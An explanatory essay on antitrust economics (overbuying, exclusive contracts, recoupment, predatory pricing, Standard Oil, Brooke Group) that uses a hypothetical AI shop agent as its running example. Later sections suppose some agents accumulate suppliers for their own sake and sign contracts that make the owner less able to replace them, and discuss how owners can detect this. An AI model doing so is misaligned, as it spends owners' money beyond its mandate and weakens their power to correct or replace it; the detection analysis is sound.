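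Competitors with another source of cream can also keep the agent from profiting. If a dozen other ice cream shops buy cream elsewhere and can easily make more ice cream, they will take the rival's customers and keep the agent from charging more. The rival still suffers, but the agent gains little. But the agent doesn't need market power to begin with. According to Krattenmaker and Salop, even a firm in a perfectly competitive market can gain from raising its rivals' costs, as long as the remaining competitors can't easily expand and new ones can't easily enter.

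### Ways to control an input

A firm overbuys when it takes more of an input than its business can use, and overbids when it pays more than the input is worth to the business. Alderman and Blair (2022), in *Predation by the Dominant Buyer*, see no difference between the two, because a firm can buy too much only if it is ready to bid too much. That fits an auction where everyone pays the market price, but in private deals a buyer can do one without the other. The grocery agent did both when it bought 1,000 jars of honey at $12 instead of 400 at $9. It could have only overbought, by taking 1,000 jars at the usual $9, or only overbid, by paying $12 for the usual 400 so that the beekeeper would expect $12 from the rival too.

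*Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers* (Salop, 2005) describes two aims that could justify the upfront expense of overbuying an input. A large meat packer might buy more cattle than it needs, driving up auction prices until smaller packers nearby close, and then pay less for its cattle afterwards. It could profit from this even if the price of beef never changed. Alternatively, a firm might want to keep its rivals' costs high so that it can charge its own customers more. It can gain immediately, but it also pays the higher input price. Unless it sells more, it comes out ahead only if its price rises by more than its own average cost.

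That is easier for a firm that makes part of the input itself. If a brewery grows half of its hops while its competitors buy all of theirs, a rise in the price of hops that adds a dollar to the competitors' costs adds only 50 cents to the brewery's. Occasionally, a firm may buy an input just to throw it away, which Salop calls naked overbuying. He discloses that he had been consulting for Weyerhaeuser, the company that Ross-Simmons sued. His article recommends a demanding standard for cases like the meat packer's, one that would require plaintiffs to prove below-cost pricing, among other things.

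Overbuying is hard to recognize from outside. According to Alderman and Blair, a profit-maximizing dominant log buyer limits its purchases to keep the price down. If it buys more, up to the point where the last log is worth just what it costs, it behaves like an ordinary competitor. It overbuys only beyond that point. An observer can see how many logs the firm bought and at what price, but not what the last one was worth to it. A poor harvest can also leave an inefficient sawmill without logs even when nobody has overbought.

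Under an exclusive contract, a supplier promises not to sell to the buyer's rivals, and the buyer doesn't have to purchase what the rivals would have taken. The initial sacrifice is whatever the buyer pays beyond the contract's ordinary value. It can be zero, as it would have been if the beekeeper had agreed to sell only to the grocery at the usual price. At the other extreme, the buyer has no use for the supplier's product, and the entire payment is a sacrifice. Alcoa, the aluminum company, reportedly paid utilities not to serve other aluminum producers, and Krattenmaker and Salop write that it "purchased only market power, not electric power." Even a small payment of this kind is strong evidence, because hardly any ordinary business reason could explain it.

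A firm that already owns the input can refuse to supply its rivals, but it then immediately loses the profit on those sales. It can instead keep supplying them at a higher price, which may cost it very little.

A supplier can also sell to competing firms on condition that they charge their own customers a certain price. In an example from Krattenmaker and Salop, a company supplies shopping carts to competing supermarkets provided that they raise the price of eggs and milk to the monopoly level. The supermarkets make more money and can pay the cart company for organizing the price increase. If the supplier ran a supermarket itself, it would benefit directly, since its competitors could no longer undercut it. The supplier doesn't have to lose money at first, and the competitors may be happy to agree, so an observer looking for forgone profit would find none on either side and would have to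 read the contract to detect the arrangement.

### The arithmetic of foreclosure

Some firms supply an input and also compete with the businesses that buy it. Economists call the supply side of such a firm upstream and the side that sells to the public downstream. Foreclosure is profitable if the firm gains more downstream than it loses upstream.

Suppose a firm owns a bakery and a sandwich shop. The bakery sells 100 rolls a day to a rival sandwich shop and makes 50 cents on each. That $50 a day is the most it can earn from selling to the rival. The firm's own shop makes $3 on every sandwich. If the bakery stops supplying the rival, the firm needs 17 of the rival's customers to switch to its own shop each day to make up the lost $50.

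Whether the rival's customers come to the firm's shop depends on whether the rival can buy rolls elsewhere, and at what price. Suppose another bakery will supply it for 15 cents more per roll. The rival raises its prices and sells 30 fewer sandwiches a day, and half of the lost customers go to the firm's shop. Those 15 customers bring in $45 a day, which is $5 less than the firm gives up by refusing to supply its rival.

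Now suppose the bakery keeps supplying the rival but charges 10 cents more per roll. The rival sells 20 fewer sandwiches and buys only 80 rolls. The bakery makes 60 cents on each, or $48, $2 less than before. Ten customers move to the firm's shop and bring in $30, leaving the firm $28 a day better off.

Salop and Scheffman describe the same pattern, in which a firm sacrifices upstream profits and gains much more downstream. The bakery's sacrifice is small because it had already been charging its most profitable price, and Krattenmaker and Salop point out that a small increase from that price hardly affects a supplier's profit. An observer who looks only for large sacrifices would overlook the profitable price increase and notice only the unprofitable refusal.

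A firm that doesn't own an input has to pay the owner to withhold it from rivals. Krattenmaker and Salop explain why rivals often fail to outbid the firm, even though their business is at stake. In their example, excluding rivals raises the firm's profit from 100 to 200 and cuts the rivals' profits from 75 to 25. The firm can therefore bid up to 100 to exclude them, while they will bid no more than 50 to prevent it. Customers would lose another 75 and could help the rivals outbid the firm, but there are too many customers to organize. The exclusion goes ahead even though it does more harm than good overall. If the rivals do pay to keep their supply, the payment itself can raise their costs.

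Whether a firm profits from paying to exclude a rival depends heavily on how much the firm sells. In another of Krattenmaker and Salop's examples, a large appliance store wants manufacturers to stop selling to a small one, which buys ten units at $200 each. The manufacturers could export those units instead, for $15 less per unit after shipping. The small store would have to pay $50 more per unit elsewhere, so it will offer up to $50 extra to keep its supply. The large store must then pay the manufacturers slightly more than $65 a unit, or about $650 in all. If it sells 90 units and can then raise its price by $45, it takes in an extra $4,050 and gains $3,400 overall. If it sells only ten units, the same price increase brings in $450, so it loses $200.

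### An exclusive contract for cream

The length of an agent's mandate also matters. Suppose the agent running the ice cream shop pays the dairy $500 on top of the usual price of cream. In return, the dairy guarantees deliveries in a shortage and promises not to sell to the rival. A shortage would cost the shop $1,000 and has a one-in-five chance of happening in the next three periods, so the guarantee is worth $200. If the rival could still get cream as cheaply as before, the agent would have paid $500 for something worth $200, a profit sacrifice of $300.

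The rival now pays $1 more to make each tub and raises its price. The agent raises its own price by 50 cents, which brings in an extra $50 a period on the 100 tubs it already sells. Ten of the rival's customers switch to the agent's shop, which makes $3 on each, for another $30 a period. At $80 a period, the agent earns back the $300 in 3.75 periods.

If the mandate runs for 12 periods, the agent can gain up to $960, but the rival might find another source. Suppose the effect either lasts all 12 periods or never appears. The contract then breaks even when the effect has about a 31% chance (300/960) of lasting. If the mandate ends after three periods, the agent can gain at most $240, so the owner loses $60 even if the plan works perfectly.

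The 31% figure applies only if the effect is all or nothing. More likely, the advantage could end at any time, for instance when the rival finds a new dairy. If the advantage has about a 74% chance of surviving from each period to the next, the expected gain over 12 periods is still about $300, although the chance that it lasts for all 12 is only about 4%. To judge whether the agent could reasonably have expected the contract to pay, an observer should estimate whether the advantage would last at least 3.75 periods on average.

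If the periods are long, the agent should also discount later gains. When each period is a year and the discount rate is 10%, the $960 is worth about $545 today. The effect would then need a 55% chance of lasting the full term. Alderman and Blair use the same discount rate for a firm that loses $2 million a year for five years to get rid of a rival buyer and then gains $2 million a year for ten. After discounting, the firm ends up only $49,000 ahead, which they consider meager for such a risky plan.

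With a three-period mandate, more profit for the owner can't explain the extra $300 unless the contract has some value when the mandate ends. It might have value if, for example, the owner plans to sell the shop and a buyer would pay more for a shop with exclusive rights to the local cream. An observer should check for such value before concluding that the agent made a mistake or had another goal.

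### Ordinary reasons for the same contracts

Businesses often sign exclusive contracts, and Krattenmaker and Salop think most of them do not harm competition. They expect cost savings to be the only likely effect in markets with many firms and easy entry. The agent may have had a good reason to want the dairy to itself.

One such reason is assured supply. A shop that runs out of cream in July loses its best month of sales. But a dairy can guarantee one shop's deliveries without cutting off another, so the guarantee alone doesn't explain the promise not to serve the rival. If the dairy's output in a bad year would cover only one shop, the agent could have asked for first claim on the cream during a shortage and let the rival buy the rest. An agent that asked for this and was refused has a better explanation for the exclusive contract than one that never asked. If the agent contracts for twice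 as much cream as the shop could use in its busiest summer, it is not just protecting itself against a shortage.

A buyer may also want exclusivity to protect an investment. Suppose the agent pays $2,000 for equipment that lets the dairy make a richer cream. If the rival could buy the same cream without contributing, which economists call free-riding, the agent might not pay for the equipment. A contract to prevent this would cover only the richer cream and end roughly when the shop had earned back its $2,000. If the dairy also has to stop selling the rival ordinary cream, or if the contract runs for ten years, preventing free-riding explains only part of the contract. A manufacturer may also use exclusivity to protect its reputation, by selling only through shops that store and present its product properly.

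Some supply contracts are designed to avoid a double markup, which arises when a supplier and a shop each add a profit margin without considering the other's. Suppose a cheese costs a dairy $2 to make. A shop would sell 40 a week at $6 each, and ten fewer for every dollar added to the price. If the dairy charges the shop $6 per cheese, the shop's most profitable price is $8. It sells 20 and makes $40 a week, while the dairy makes $80.

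The dairy and the shop can do better if the dairy charges $2 per cheese plus a fee of $100 a week. The shop's most profitable price is then $6. It sells 40 cheeses and keeps $60 after paying the fee. The dairy makes $100, and customers pay $2 less per cheese. This arrangement works without any promise to turn other shops away, so avoiding a double markup is a weak justification for an exclusivity clause. An observer who saw only the $100 fee, though, might mistake it for a payment to exclude other shops. Customers' prices can help distinguish removing a double markup from weakening rivals, since they should fall in the first case and usually rise in the second. The comparison is less useful if the cost of milk or the weather changed at the same time.

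The rival's alternatives are also worth checking. If the rival could have bought cream elsewhere at nearly the same price, and the agent knew this, the agent probably wasn't trying to weaken it, however odd the contract looks. That motive is likely if the agent approached only dairies that the rival could use. Salop calls it "stark naked" when a firm pays suppliers that serve only its rivals to stop supplying those rivals. The firm can't be paying to assure its own supply, because it gets no supplies in return.

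Salop also notes that defendants and their lawyers sometimes invent a business reason to use in litigation. An AI agent's owner can guard against this by asking for the reason before approving the contract. Krattenmaker and Salop would require a firm to prove specific, measurable savings once its opponents had shown that a contract probably gave it power over price. The owner of the ice cream shop could ask for the same proof much earlier. The delivery guarantee accounts for $200 of the $500, and the agent should be able to explain the other $300 without mentioning the rival.

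## Recoupment and motive

If an agent can explain $300 of the price of an exclusive contract only by mentioning the rival, its owner still has to find out what the agent expected to get for that money. When someone accuses a firm of selling at a loss to drive out a rival, US courts ask the narrower question of whether the firm could expect to recoup the loss. A plaintiff who can't show that recoupment was likely enough loses.

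### Why courts ask whether a loss can pay

*Post-Profit Antitrust* (Francis, 2025) describes how heavily courts rely on the assumption that businesses maximize profit. It quotes the Supreme Court's remark in the Weyerhaeuser lumber case that "without a dangerous probability of recoupment, it is highly unlikely" that a firm would attempt predation. A firm that wants profit will not pay more to remove a rival than the removal is worth.

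Hovenkamp (2006), in *The Law of Exclusionary Pricing*, adds that courts are bad at recognizing predatory prices, so they should leave alone any scheme that would only hurt the firm that tried it. He thinks punishing an innocent price cut does more damage than missing a predatory one, because the threat of triple damages would discourage price cuts by firms that were never in court. He concedes that this claim is difficult to test. But an owner who wrongly suspects an AI agent wastes some time on its records and deters nobody else, so it makes sense for owners to investigate cases that a court should dismiss.

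A firm may have something to recoup even if it never sells below cost. Hovenkamp imagines a dominant firm with costs of $6 a unit whose most profitable price today is $10. At $10, new competitors would enter and bring the price down to the competitive level within four years. At $8, they would stay away. If the competitive price is $6 and the firm sells the same quantity either way, it can earn $4 a unit for four years or $2 a unit indefinitely. Without discounting, the firm would need eight years at $8 to match its total profit from charging $10. An agent instructed to earn as much as possible in five years should therefore charge $10.

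### McGee's case against predation

McGee (1958) argued in *Predatory Price Cutting* that predatory pricing would hardly ever be worthwhile. He was studying Standard Oil, which John D. Rockefeller had supposedly built into a refining monopoly by underselling competitors in one local market after another.

McGee reasoned that a price war hurts the aggressor most. To push the price down, a firm has to serve the customers it lures away from its rivals, and it loses money on each of them. If it has 75% of the market and the same unit costs as everyone else, it loses about three times as much as all its rivals together. The rivals can also close for a while, leave the firm with all the unprofitable business, and reopen when it raises its price. Even if a rival goes bankrupt, somebody else can buy its idle refinery and start it up again.

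McGee thought the firm would do better to buy its rivals than to start a price war. Suppose a refinery is worth $1 million to its owner, and its removal is worth $3 million to the firm. A sale at any price in between leaves both better off, and the monopoly profits begin immediately. If the firm spends $1 million on a price war instead, it has to wait for those profits and may still have to buy the refinery.

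The trial record seemed to support McGee. Standard had acquired 123 refineries, but he found few specific allegations that it had cut prices to drive refiners out. Dalton and Esposito (2007) later re-examined the record in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*. According to Giocoli in Antitrust Chronicle, they found a series of mistakes and omissions in McGee's account of the facts. McGee's logic has still been more influential than his history, and Dalton and Esposito themselves describe his article as an apparent foundation of the Supreme Court's position on predatory pricing.

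Only part of this logic applies to an AI agent. An agent that stocks a grocery usually has no authority to buy the shop across the street, so its not trying to is no evidence about its motive. McGee's point about who loses more does apply. If the grocery gives up $3,500 to deprive its rival of $500 in honey profits, and the rival loses nothing else, the purchase was a poor way to make money for the owner.

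### *Matsushita*

The U.S. Supreme Court turned this kind of skepticism into a rule about evidence in *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986). Two American companies, Zenith and the successor to the television maker Emerson, accused 21 Japanese and Japanese-controlled companies of conspiring for some 20 years. They alleged that the defendants had kept television prices high in Japan and used the profits to sell at a loss in the United States until their American competitors failed. Expert testimony put the losses as high as 25% of sales.

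An appeals court thought a jury could reasonably infer a conspiracy. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, and held that a plaintiff whose claim makes no economic sense needs more persuasive evidence than usual. This claim made little sense because the companies would have had to bear heavy losses for uncertain gains. The Court called their failure to drive out the American manufacturers after two decades "strong evidence" that no conspiracy existed. It also worried that mistaken inferences would discourage the low prices that antitrust law is supposed to protect.

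The companies had an ordinary reason to sell cheaply abroad. The appeals court itself had noted that their factories could make more televisions than Japan needed and had to run close to full capacity to make a profit. Exporting the surplus may well have been more profitable than leaving the factories partly idle.

Another possibility, which matters more for AI agents, is that the Japanese companies wanted growth more than profit. Francis cites several scholars who think this may be true, and the dissenting justices criticized the majority for assuming otherwise. A company that wants to be large can sell at a loss for 20 years without expecting to get the money back. Two decades of unrecovered losses are therefore good evidence against a plan to make money, but much weaker evidence against a plan to grow.

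Lower courts disagree about how broadly to read *Matsushita*. Some reject any antitrust claim that makes no economic sense, while others only require stronger proof. Francis favors the milder reading because the Court asked for "more persuasive evidence" and did not rule such claims out. The U.S. Department of Justice says recoupment became central with *Matsushita* and another 1986 decision, seven years before *Brooke Group* set the requirement that courts now apply.

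### How a price war can pay

Since McGee wrote, economists have found several ways a predator can profit. Crocioni and Giardino-Karlinger, also writing in Antitrust Chronicle, explain that the argument that predation is unprofitable holds when everyone has perfect information, but can fail when rivals or their lenders are unsure what they are facing.

A predator can gain a reputation for fighting competitors. Suppose a grocery chain has branches in 20 towns, and a different competitor is considering opening in each, one after another. Tolerating a competitor costs the chain $1,000, and fighting one costs $2,000. Fighting would be a mistake if there were only one town. But if one fight deters the other 19 competitors, the chain spends an extra $1,000 and saves $19,000.

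This plan has a problem. In the 20th and last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it will not fight, and the competitor there knows it. A fight in the 19th town therefore can't deter the competitor in the 20th, so the chain has no reason to fight in the 19th town either. The same reasoning works backward to the first town, so the threat of a fight deters no one.

In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed that the strategy can still work if competitors think there is a small chance that the chain's manager fights whatever the cost. A manager who cares only about profit then gains by imitating such a manager, because tolerating even one competitor would reveal the pretense. The imitation can continue until only a few towns are left. An observer can't distinguish a manager who fights for profit from one who just likes fighting until near the end,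 when the profit-seeker stops.

A predator can also cause its rival's lenders to stop lending. McGee's successors at the University of Chicago argued that a sound business could always borrow enough to survive a price war. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) explained why it might not be able to. A lender who sees poor results can't easily tell whether the borrower was unlucky, badly managed or the victim of a price war. Lenders protect themselves by cutting off borrowers who do badly, which gives a competitor a reason to hurt a borrower's results.

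Suppose a bank will renew a rival shop's loan only if the shop has a decent year, which normally has an 80% chance. A price war that costs the grocery $2,000 would lower that chance to 30%, making the rival 50 percentage points more likely to close. If the closure is worth $5,000 to the grocery, the price war is worth $2,500 on average, which is more than it costs. This holds even if the rival is just as efficient as the grocery.

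In related models, a low price misleads the rival itself into thinking that the predator has very low costs, or that there are too few customers for two shops, so the rival leaves. Crocioni and Giardino-Karlinger point out that none of these theories requires the predator to charge less than its short-run marginal cost.

A price cut can also pay off without driving a rival out of the market. Where a few firms keep prices high together, one may cut its price to punish another for undercutting the group. Hovenkamp thinks this is much more likely to be rational than trying to drive a rival out, because the punished firm can end the price war by raising its price again, which benefits all the firms at their customers' expense.

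Finally, a firm can lose money in one market and earn it back in another. Crocioni and Giardino-Karlinger describe a British case about Napp, a company that sold slow-release morphine to hospitals at discounts of more than 90%. Hospitals accounted for only 10–14% of sales. Patients who started on Napp's brand in hospital were more likely to ask for it at home, and Napp charged much more for the drug outside hospitals. Napp argued in its defense that these later sales paid for the discounts. A tribunal found the argument circular, since the later sales were so profitable only because the hospital discounts had hindered competition for them.

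In 2019 the European Commission similarly found that the chipmaker Qualcomm had sold two important customers, Huawei and ZTE, certain advanced chips below cost to contain a start-up called Icera. Qualcomm's losses were fairly small because few devices used those chips, and the market it was protecting was many times larger.

With an AI agent, it also matters who owns the business that gains in the other market. If the grocery's owner has a second shop in the next town, a loss on honey in one shop may reasonably pay off in the other. But if the gain goes to an unrelated café that the agent also works for, the grocery's owner has paid for the café's advantage. Adding up the agent's profits across all its clients would hide this, so an observer should count only what returns to the person whose money the agent spent.

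### Plans on paper

When the arithmetic is inconclusive, an investigator may turn to the firm's own documents. European courts give such documents a definite role under a rule from a case about the chemicals company AKZO, which had cut prices to selected customers after a competitor entered its market. The rule applies only to dominant firms and depends on both average variable cost and average total cost, which also includes a share of fixed costs such as rent.

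Suppose a dominant bakery spends $1 a loaf on flour and wages, and fixed costs such as rent add another 50 cents. If it charges 90 cents, European courts presume that its only aim is to eliminate a competitor. If it charges $1.20, the price is illegal only as part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. Prices between $1 and $1.50 require this extra evidence because they can have an innocent explanation. At $1.20, each loaf contributes 20 cents toward the rent, so a bakery with idle ovens might sensibly accept that price for a while.

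European courts don't require separate proof of recoupment. Crocioni and Giardino-Karlinger explain that if a firm is already dominant, it can presumably earn back its losses once the rival has gone. They think this presumption works well when the loss and the payoff occur in the same market. When the payoff comes from another market, they suggest looking for evidence of how the firm would gain power there.

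American courts are more cautious about relying on aggressive documents as evidence. Francis calls it an axiom of US antitrust law that a wish to profit at rivals' expense is not incriminating in itself. A sales manager who promises to bury the competition may only be planning to offer a better product.

But Francis does not want courts to ignore documents. Judges in many fields of law use a company's stated plans, past practices and general strategy to work out what it did or will do. In one merger case, a court accepted that a small tax-preparation company was unlikely to expand, because its co-founder had testified that it was a "lifestyle" company.

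A plan is better evidence than an attitude, probably even more so for AI agents than for sales managers. Language models learned to write from people, many of whom talk about crushing their competitors. If the grocery agent writes that it will crush the shop across the street, the owner learns little. A schedule showing when the rival will run out of honey, and what the grocery will charge afterward, connects the loss to the rival's weakness. But it would also suggest that the agent was trying to make money for its owner. Whether an agent's written reasoning reflects what produced its choice is a separate problem.

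### Firms that want something else

Francis accepts that profit maximization is a good guide to what most businesses do most of the time, but he objects that courts treat it as a fact about every business. He describes five kinds of exception: firms that act on values, firms that pursue some measure other than profit, firms that make mistakes, nonprofits, and state-owned companies. For example, Chick-fil-A closes on Sundays for religious reasons, and Instagram had no revenue when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. In 2018, the Association of Art Museum Directors asked its 243 members to stop exchanging works with two museums that had sold art for purposes the association prohibits.

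In one of Francis's hypothetical cases, AutoCo has a monopoly in brake drums and also makes brake pads. Its chief executive takes offense at something a rival pad maker's chief executive says at a party. In revenge, AutoCo refuses to sell drums to anyone who doesn't also buy its pads. Some customers dislike the pads, so AutoCo's overall profit falls. The rival loses even more, and AutoCo can then charge somewhat more for pads. A court that assumes profit maximization may conclude that AutoCo must have had an efficient reason for the policy.

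Francis would let plaintiffs either argue, as they do now, that a firm out for profit would cause the harm, or use documents, testimony and past conduct to prove that this particular firm caused it at its own expense. He would also abolish the recoupment requirement, because customers who pay more are no better off if the firm acted out of spite rather than greed. He offers a more cautious alternative in which only the FTC could bring such cases.

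Under what he calls the Spear-Tip Rule, the harm still has to come from weakening rivals' ability or incentive to compete, in a way that gives someone more power over prices. A supplier that raises its prices out of spite does not meet this test.

The other limit bars defendants from claiming to be uninterested in profit unless the plaintiff has already raised the subject. Francis imagines an executive, Discount Dave, who wants to buy a competitor and sincerely promises to keep prices low. Francis would have the court disregard the promise because Dave might change his mind or lose his job, and because every company would fill its files with such promises if they worked.

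The rule about defendants adapts well to AI agents, which also write much of their own record. If the grocery agent wrote that it only wanted to help the beekeeper, its owner should hesitate to clear it on that basis. The Spear-Tip Rule is too narrow for owners, who would want to know why an agent is collecting exclusive contracts with suppliers nobody else uses, even though this has no effect on prices.

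### Why recoupment means something different for an agent

Francis shows that courts can wrongly clear a firm because its conduct was unprofitable. The recoupment test has a further problem when applied to an AI agent. No antitrust source seems to discuss this problem, because it arises only when the suspect acts on someone else's instructions and spends someone else's money.

Predation is a less likely explanation for a firm's loss if the firm had no prospect of earning the money back. If an AI agent had no prospect of earning back a loss within its mandate, it is less likely that the agent was obeying an instruction to make as much profit as possible. The remaining explanations are an error, a misread deadline or a goal that the owner never assigned. If the agent could have earned the money back in time, it may just have been following the instruction.

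An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 shop agents have acquired a tendency to accumulate suppliers as an end in itself, and each agent gets the chance to sign a costly exclusive contract. Eight of those 10 sign whether or not the contract will be profitable.

If the contract will pay within the mandate, perhaps 594 of the 990 ordinary agents (60%) sign it too. Only 8 of the 602 signers (1.3%) are then accumulators, so signing is very weak evidence that an agent is one. If the contract can't pay before the mandate ends, ordinary agents sign it only by mistake. Suppose about 40 of them (4%) do. Then 8 of about 48 signers, or one in six, are accumulators.

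Even then, five out of six signers have made a mistake. The test should become more informative as AI agents get better at running businesses, because mistakes will cause fewer of their losses.

Signing the profitable contract doesn't rule out power-seeking either. Eight accumulators signed it, and their accounts look no different from those of the 594 agents that were doing their job. The same problem arises with the grocery chain's manager in the early towns, where fighting for profit looks the same as fighting for its own sake.

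An observer who finds a loss that the agent could not recoup in time can check for general carelessness by looking at purchases that don't affect the rival, and for a misread deadline by looking at how long the agent's other commitments run. An agent that thinks the shop will stay open for three years, even though the lease ends in the autumn, may also sign a two-year internet contract or buy a freezer that it could have rented. It is more worrying if the agent's other commitments fit the lease, so that it rents the freezer and pays for the internet by the month, but it still signs a three-year exclusive contract with the only dairy in town.

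### When the agent doesn't know how long it has

Many owners will not set a deadline, so the agent has to guess how long it will be able to collect a contract's benefits. The exclusive cream contract cost $300 more than its ordinary value and brought in $80 a period, so it needed 3.75 periods to recover the extra cost. Suppose the agent is sure of the first period, and after each period there is a fixed chance that the owner lets it continue. Suppose also that the advantage lasts as long as the mandate does, and that there is no discounting.

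| Chance of continuing after each period | Expected number of periods | Expected return | Expected result for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $160 | –$140 |
| 70% | 3.3 | $267 | –$33 |
| 80% | 5 | $400 | +$100 |
| 90% | 10 | $800 | +$500 |

The contract breaks even if the chance of recouping the sacrifice is about 73%. An agent that reasonably put that chance at 80% was serving its owner, even if the owner closes the shop a month later and never gets the money. If the agent put it at 50% and signed anyway, it expected a loss, so its choice needs another explanation. But reasonable estimates could easily fall on either side of 73%, so for many contracts the observer won't be able to tell whether the sacrifice was recoupable.

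Adding a second source of uncertainty lowers the contract's expected return. Suppose the mandate has an 85% chance of surviving each period, and so does the advantage over the rival. With only one of these risks, the expected return would be $533. With both, the chance that the agent keeps collecting from one period to the next falls to about 72%, and the expected return is $288, slightly less than the contract cost. An agent that considered each risk separately could easily make the ordinary but fairly subtle error of approving a contract that it should have refused.

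The agent may also be able to affect how long its mandate lasts. If the dairy deals only with the agent, and the owner would have trouble taking over the relationship, the contract makes the owner less likely to replace the agent. The agent could then forecast a long mandate quite accurately and show that the contract is profitable, but only because the contract helps keep the agent in place. This resembles Napp's defense, in which the profits that justified the discounts depended on the discounts' effect on competition. An observer should redo the calculation using how long the mandate would probably last without the contract.

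Owners can make the evidence clearer by setting an end date. A long exclusive contract or a costly fight to build a reputation is then harder to explain as service to the owner, as in the last of the chain's 20 towns. But an end date also gives an obedient agent less reason to protect anything that pays off later, including the beekeeper's goodwill. An owner who expects to stay in business may prefer to keep the mandate open and accept that the agent's losses will be harder to interpret.

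## The record in predatory pricing cases

Courts have been inferring predatory motives from losses for more than a century, but their decisions don't reliably show how often the inference is right, because a verdict doesn't prove what a firm intended. A predator may win because nobody can document its costs, and a firm may lose because of something else it did, even if its pricing wasn't predatory.

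In 1971 Roland Koller examined 123 federal antitrust cases, going back to 1890, in which behavior resembling predation allegedly played a significant role. According to Giocoli in Antitrust Chronicle, 95 of these cases ended in convictions, but Koller thought the defendant had attempted predation in only seven of those and succeeded in four. Zerbe and Cooper re-examined his sample in 1982 and counted at least 27 cases of predatory pricing.

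If Koller was right, 88 of the 95 convictions (93%) were wrong about the pricing, but the figure could be 68 (72%) or lower if Zerbe and Cooper were right. Many of these defendants may have broken the law in other ways, so neither figure is an error rate for the courts. Court records also leave out predators that nobody sued and firms whose reputations kept any rival from challenging them.

The cases are more useful when examined one at a time. In some, later researchers had better evidence than the court did, or at least more time to study it.

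### Standard Oil

The Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. The government had accused the company of predatory pricing in more than a hundred local markets, saying that it sold cheaply where it had competitors and made up the losses elsewhere. The Court agreed, but it also condemned many of the company's other practices, so the ruling doesn't establish how much the pricing mattered.

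McGee tested his argument that predation rarely pays by going through a trial transcript of more than 11,000 pages. He found fewer than ten small oil dealers whose sale or disappearance seemed related to local price cuts. Some refiners had done very well by selling to Standard Oil. David Reighard, who sold it three refineries, testified that the bonus he asked for was as much as he could have made in 15 or 20 years.

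McGee also found innocent explanations for some of the failures. A former Standard employee blamed the company's delivery wagons for ruining Cleveland's kerosene peddlers, whose numbers fell from 115 in 1902 to 40 in 1908. But over the same period, according to a Standard witness, the number of natural gas meters in the city rose from zero to almost 84,000. This would have reduced demand for kerosene, since households could use gas for heat and light instead.

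Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, thinks McGee was far too quick to clear Standard Oil. McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs, which is the only way to show that it didn't sell at a loss. When witnesses disagreed, he tended to side with Standard. For example, a former employee testified that a year of price cutting had put a dealer in Paris, Illinois, out of business. McGee noted that another employee denied it, and didn't investigate further. He also focused heavily on who had started each price war, although a firm can respond to an ordinary price cut with a predatory one.

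Dalton and Esposito read the same transcript and found considerable evidence of predatory pricing, much of it from Standard's own staff. Leslie reports that one manager acknowledged selling oil at a loss in Minnesota for most of 1903 and 1904. A salesman for Standard's St. Joseph office once cut the price of a gallon from 12 cents to 5, when freight alone cost 2 cents. Leslie considers Dalton and Esposito's definition of predation too broad, because it would include an efficient firm that drives out a rival without pricing below cost, but the testimony about losses doesn't depend on that definition.

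Some of the best figures come from outside the trial, in a 1907 study of oil prices by the US Bureau of Corporations that McGee didn't mention. The Bureau controlled for the date, the grade of oil and the method of delivery. It reported that in 1896 Standard's company in St. Louis had attacked some new competitors by cutting its price, which turned a profit of 2.4 cents a gallon into a loss of 1.3 cents. The full 3.7-cent drop overstates the sacrifice, since new competition would have reduced the profit anyway. But competition alone doesn't explain why a company would keep selling at a loss.

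Standard also limited its losses by setting up companies that posed as independent sellers and undercut its rivals' prices only to those rivals' customers. It used as many as seven of them against a Southern competitor called Red C. McGee had assumed instead that a dominant firm in a price war would lose money on all its sales.

Suppose Standard sells 7,500 gallons a month in a town and its rival sells 2,500. If Standard charges everyone a cent a gallon below cost, it loses at least $75 a month. If it instead uses a bogus company to offer that price only to the rival's customers, it loses at most $25 a month and keeps its usual profit on its own 7,500 gallons.

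Standard may have used false names partly to avoid annoying the customers who paid full price. But the journalist Ida Tarbell, who published a history of the company in 1904, reported that the bogus companies left once the real independent had gone. If they had been making money from bargain hunters, Standard would have had a reason to keep them open.

McGee and his critics also disagree about a refinery in Colorado. After a price war of about two years, the Rocky Mountain Oil Company stopped refining, and the price of oil returned to 15 cents a gallon, its level before the company entered the market. McGee thought the refinery's owners, who already supplied Standard under another company's name, had opened it to sell more than their contract allowed and closed it when they got better terms. Leslie replies that cartels sometimes use predatory prices to punish members who cheat, so McGee's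 story doesn't rule out predation. He adds that no new refineries appeared for 11 years, which would give a monopolist a long time to earn back its losses.

The argument continues. In 2025 the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* revisited it, along with the secret discounts that railroads gave the company. Those discounts make low prices harder to interpret, because a price that ruins a rival can still be profitable for a firm that pays less for freight. Standard probably sold below cost in some places, but nobody has shown how much this contributed to its monopoly.

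### *Brooke Group* and the cases that followed

American courts now apply a rule that the Supreme Court set in *Brooke Group* (1993). Liggett, a small cigarette maker, had started selling generic cigarettes at a discount. Brown & Williamson, a larger competitor, brought out its own generics and gave wholesalers increasingly large rebates. Liggett claimed that Brown & Williamson was deliberately losing money to make Liggett raise its prices, because cheap generics were taking customers from expensive brands.

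The Court accepted that a jury could reasonably find that Brown & Williamson had intended this and had sold generics below cost for about 18 months. Liggett still lost, because Brown & Williamson could have earned back its losses only if the other cigarette makers also kept their prices high without any agreement, and the Court thought this too unlikely.

Under *Brooke Group*, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant's price was below an appropriate measure of its costs, and that the defendant was likely enough to recoup its losses. Hemphill and Weiser (2018), in *Beyond Brooke Group*, point out that the Court adopted both requirements without hearing anyone argue against them, because Liggett's side had conceded them. Edlin notes that Liggett's lawyer was Phillip Areeda, who had helped propose the requirements. Hemphill and Weiser also found that the justices had first voted to rule for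 Liggett, but Justice Kennedy switched sides and wrote the opinion against it.

Hemphill and Weiser think the requirements of below-cost pricing and likely recoupment fit together badly. Knowingly selling below cost already suggests that a firm expects to get the money back. If a court clears the firm because recoupment was unlikely, either the court has missed a predator or the firm has made a mistake. They would rather weigh both kinds of evidence together. A very deep price cut would then make up for some uncertainty about recoupment, although the Court has ruled that the price cut can't be the only evidence.

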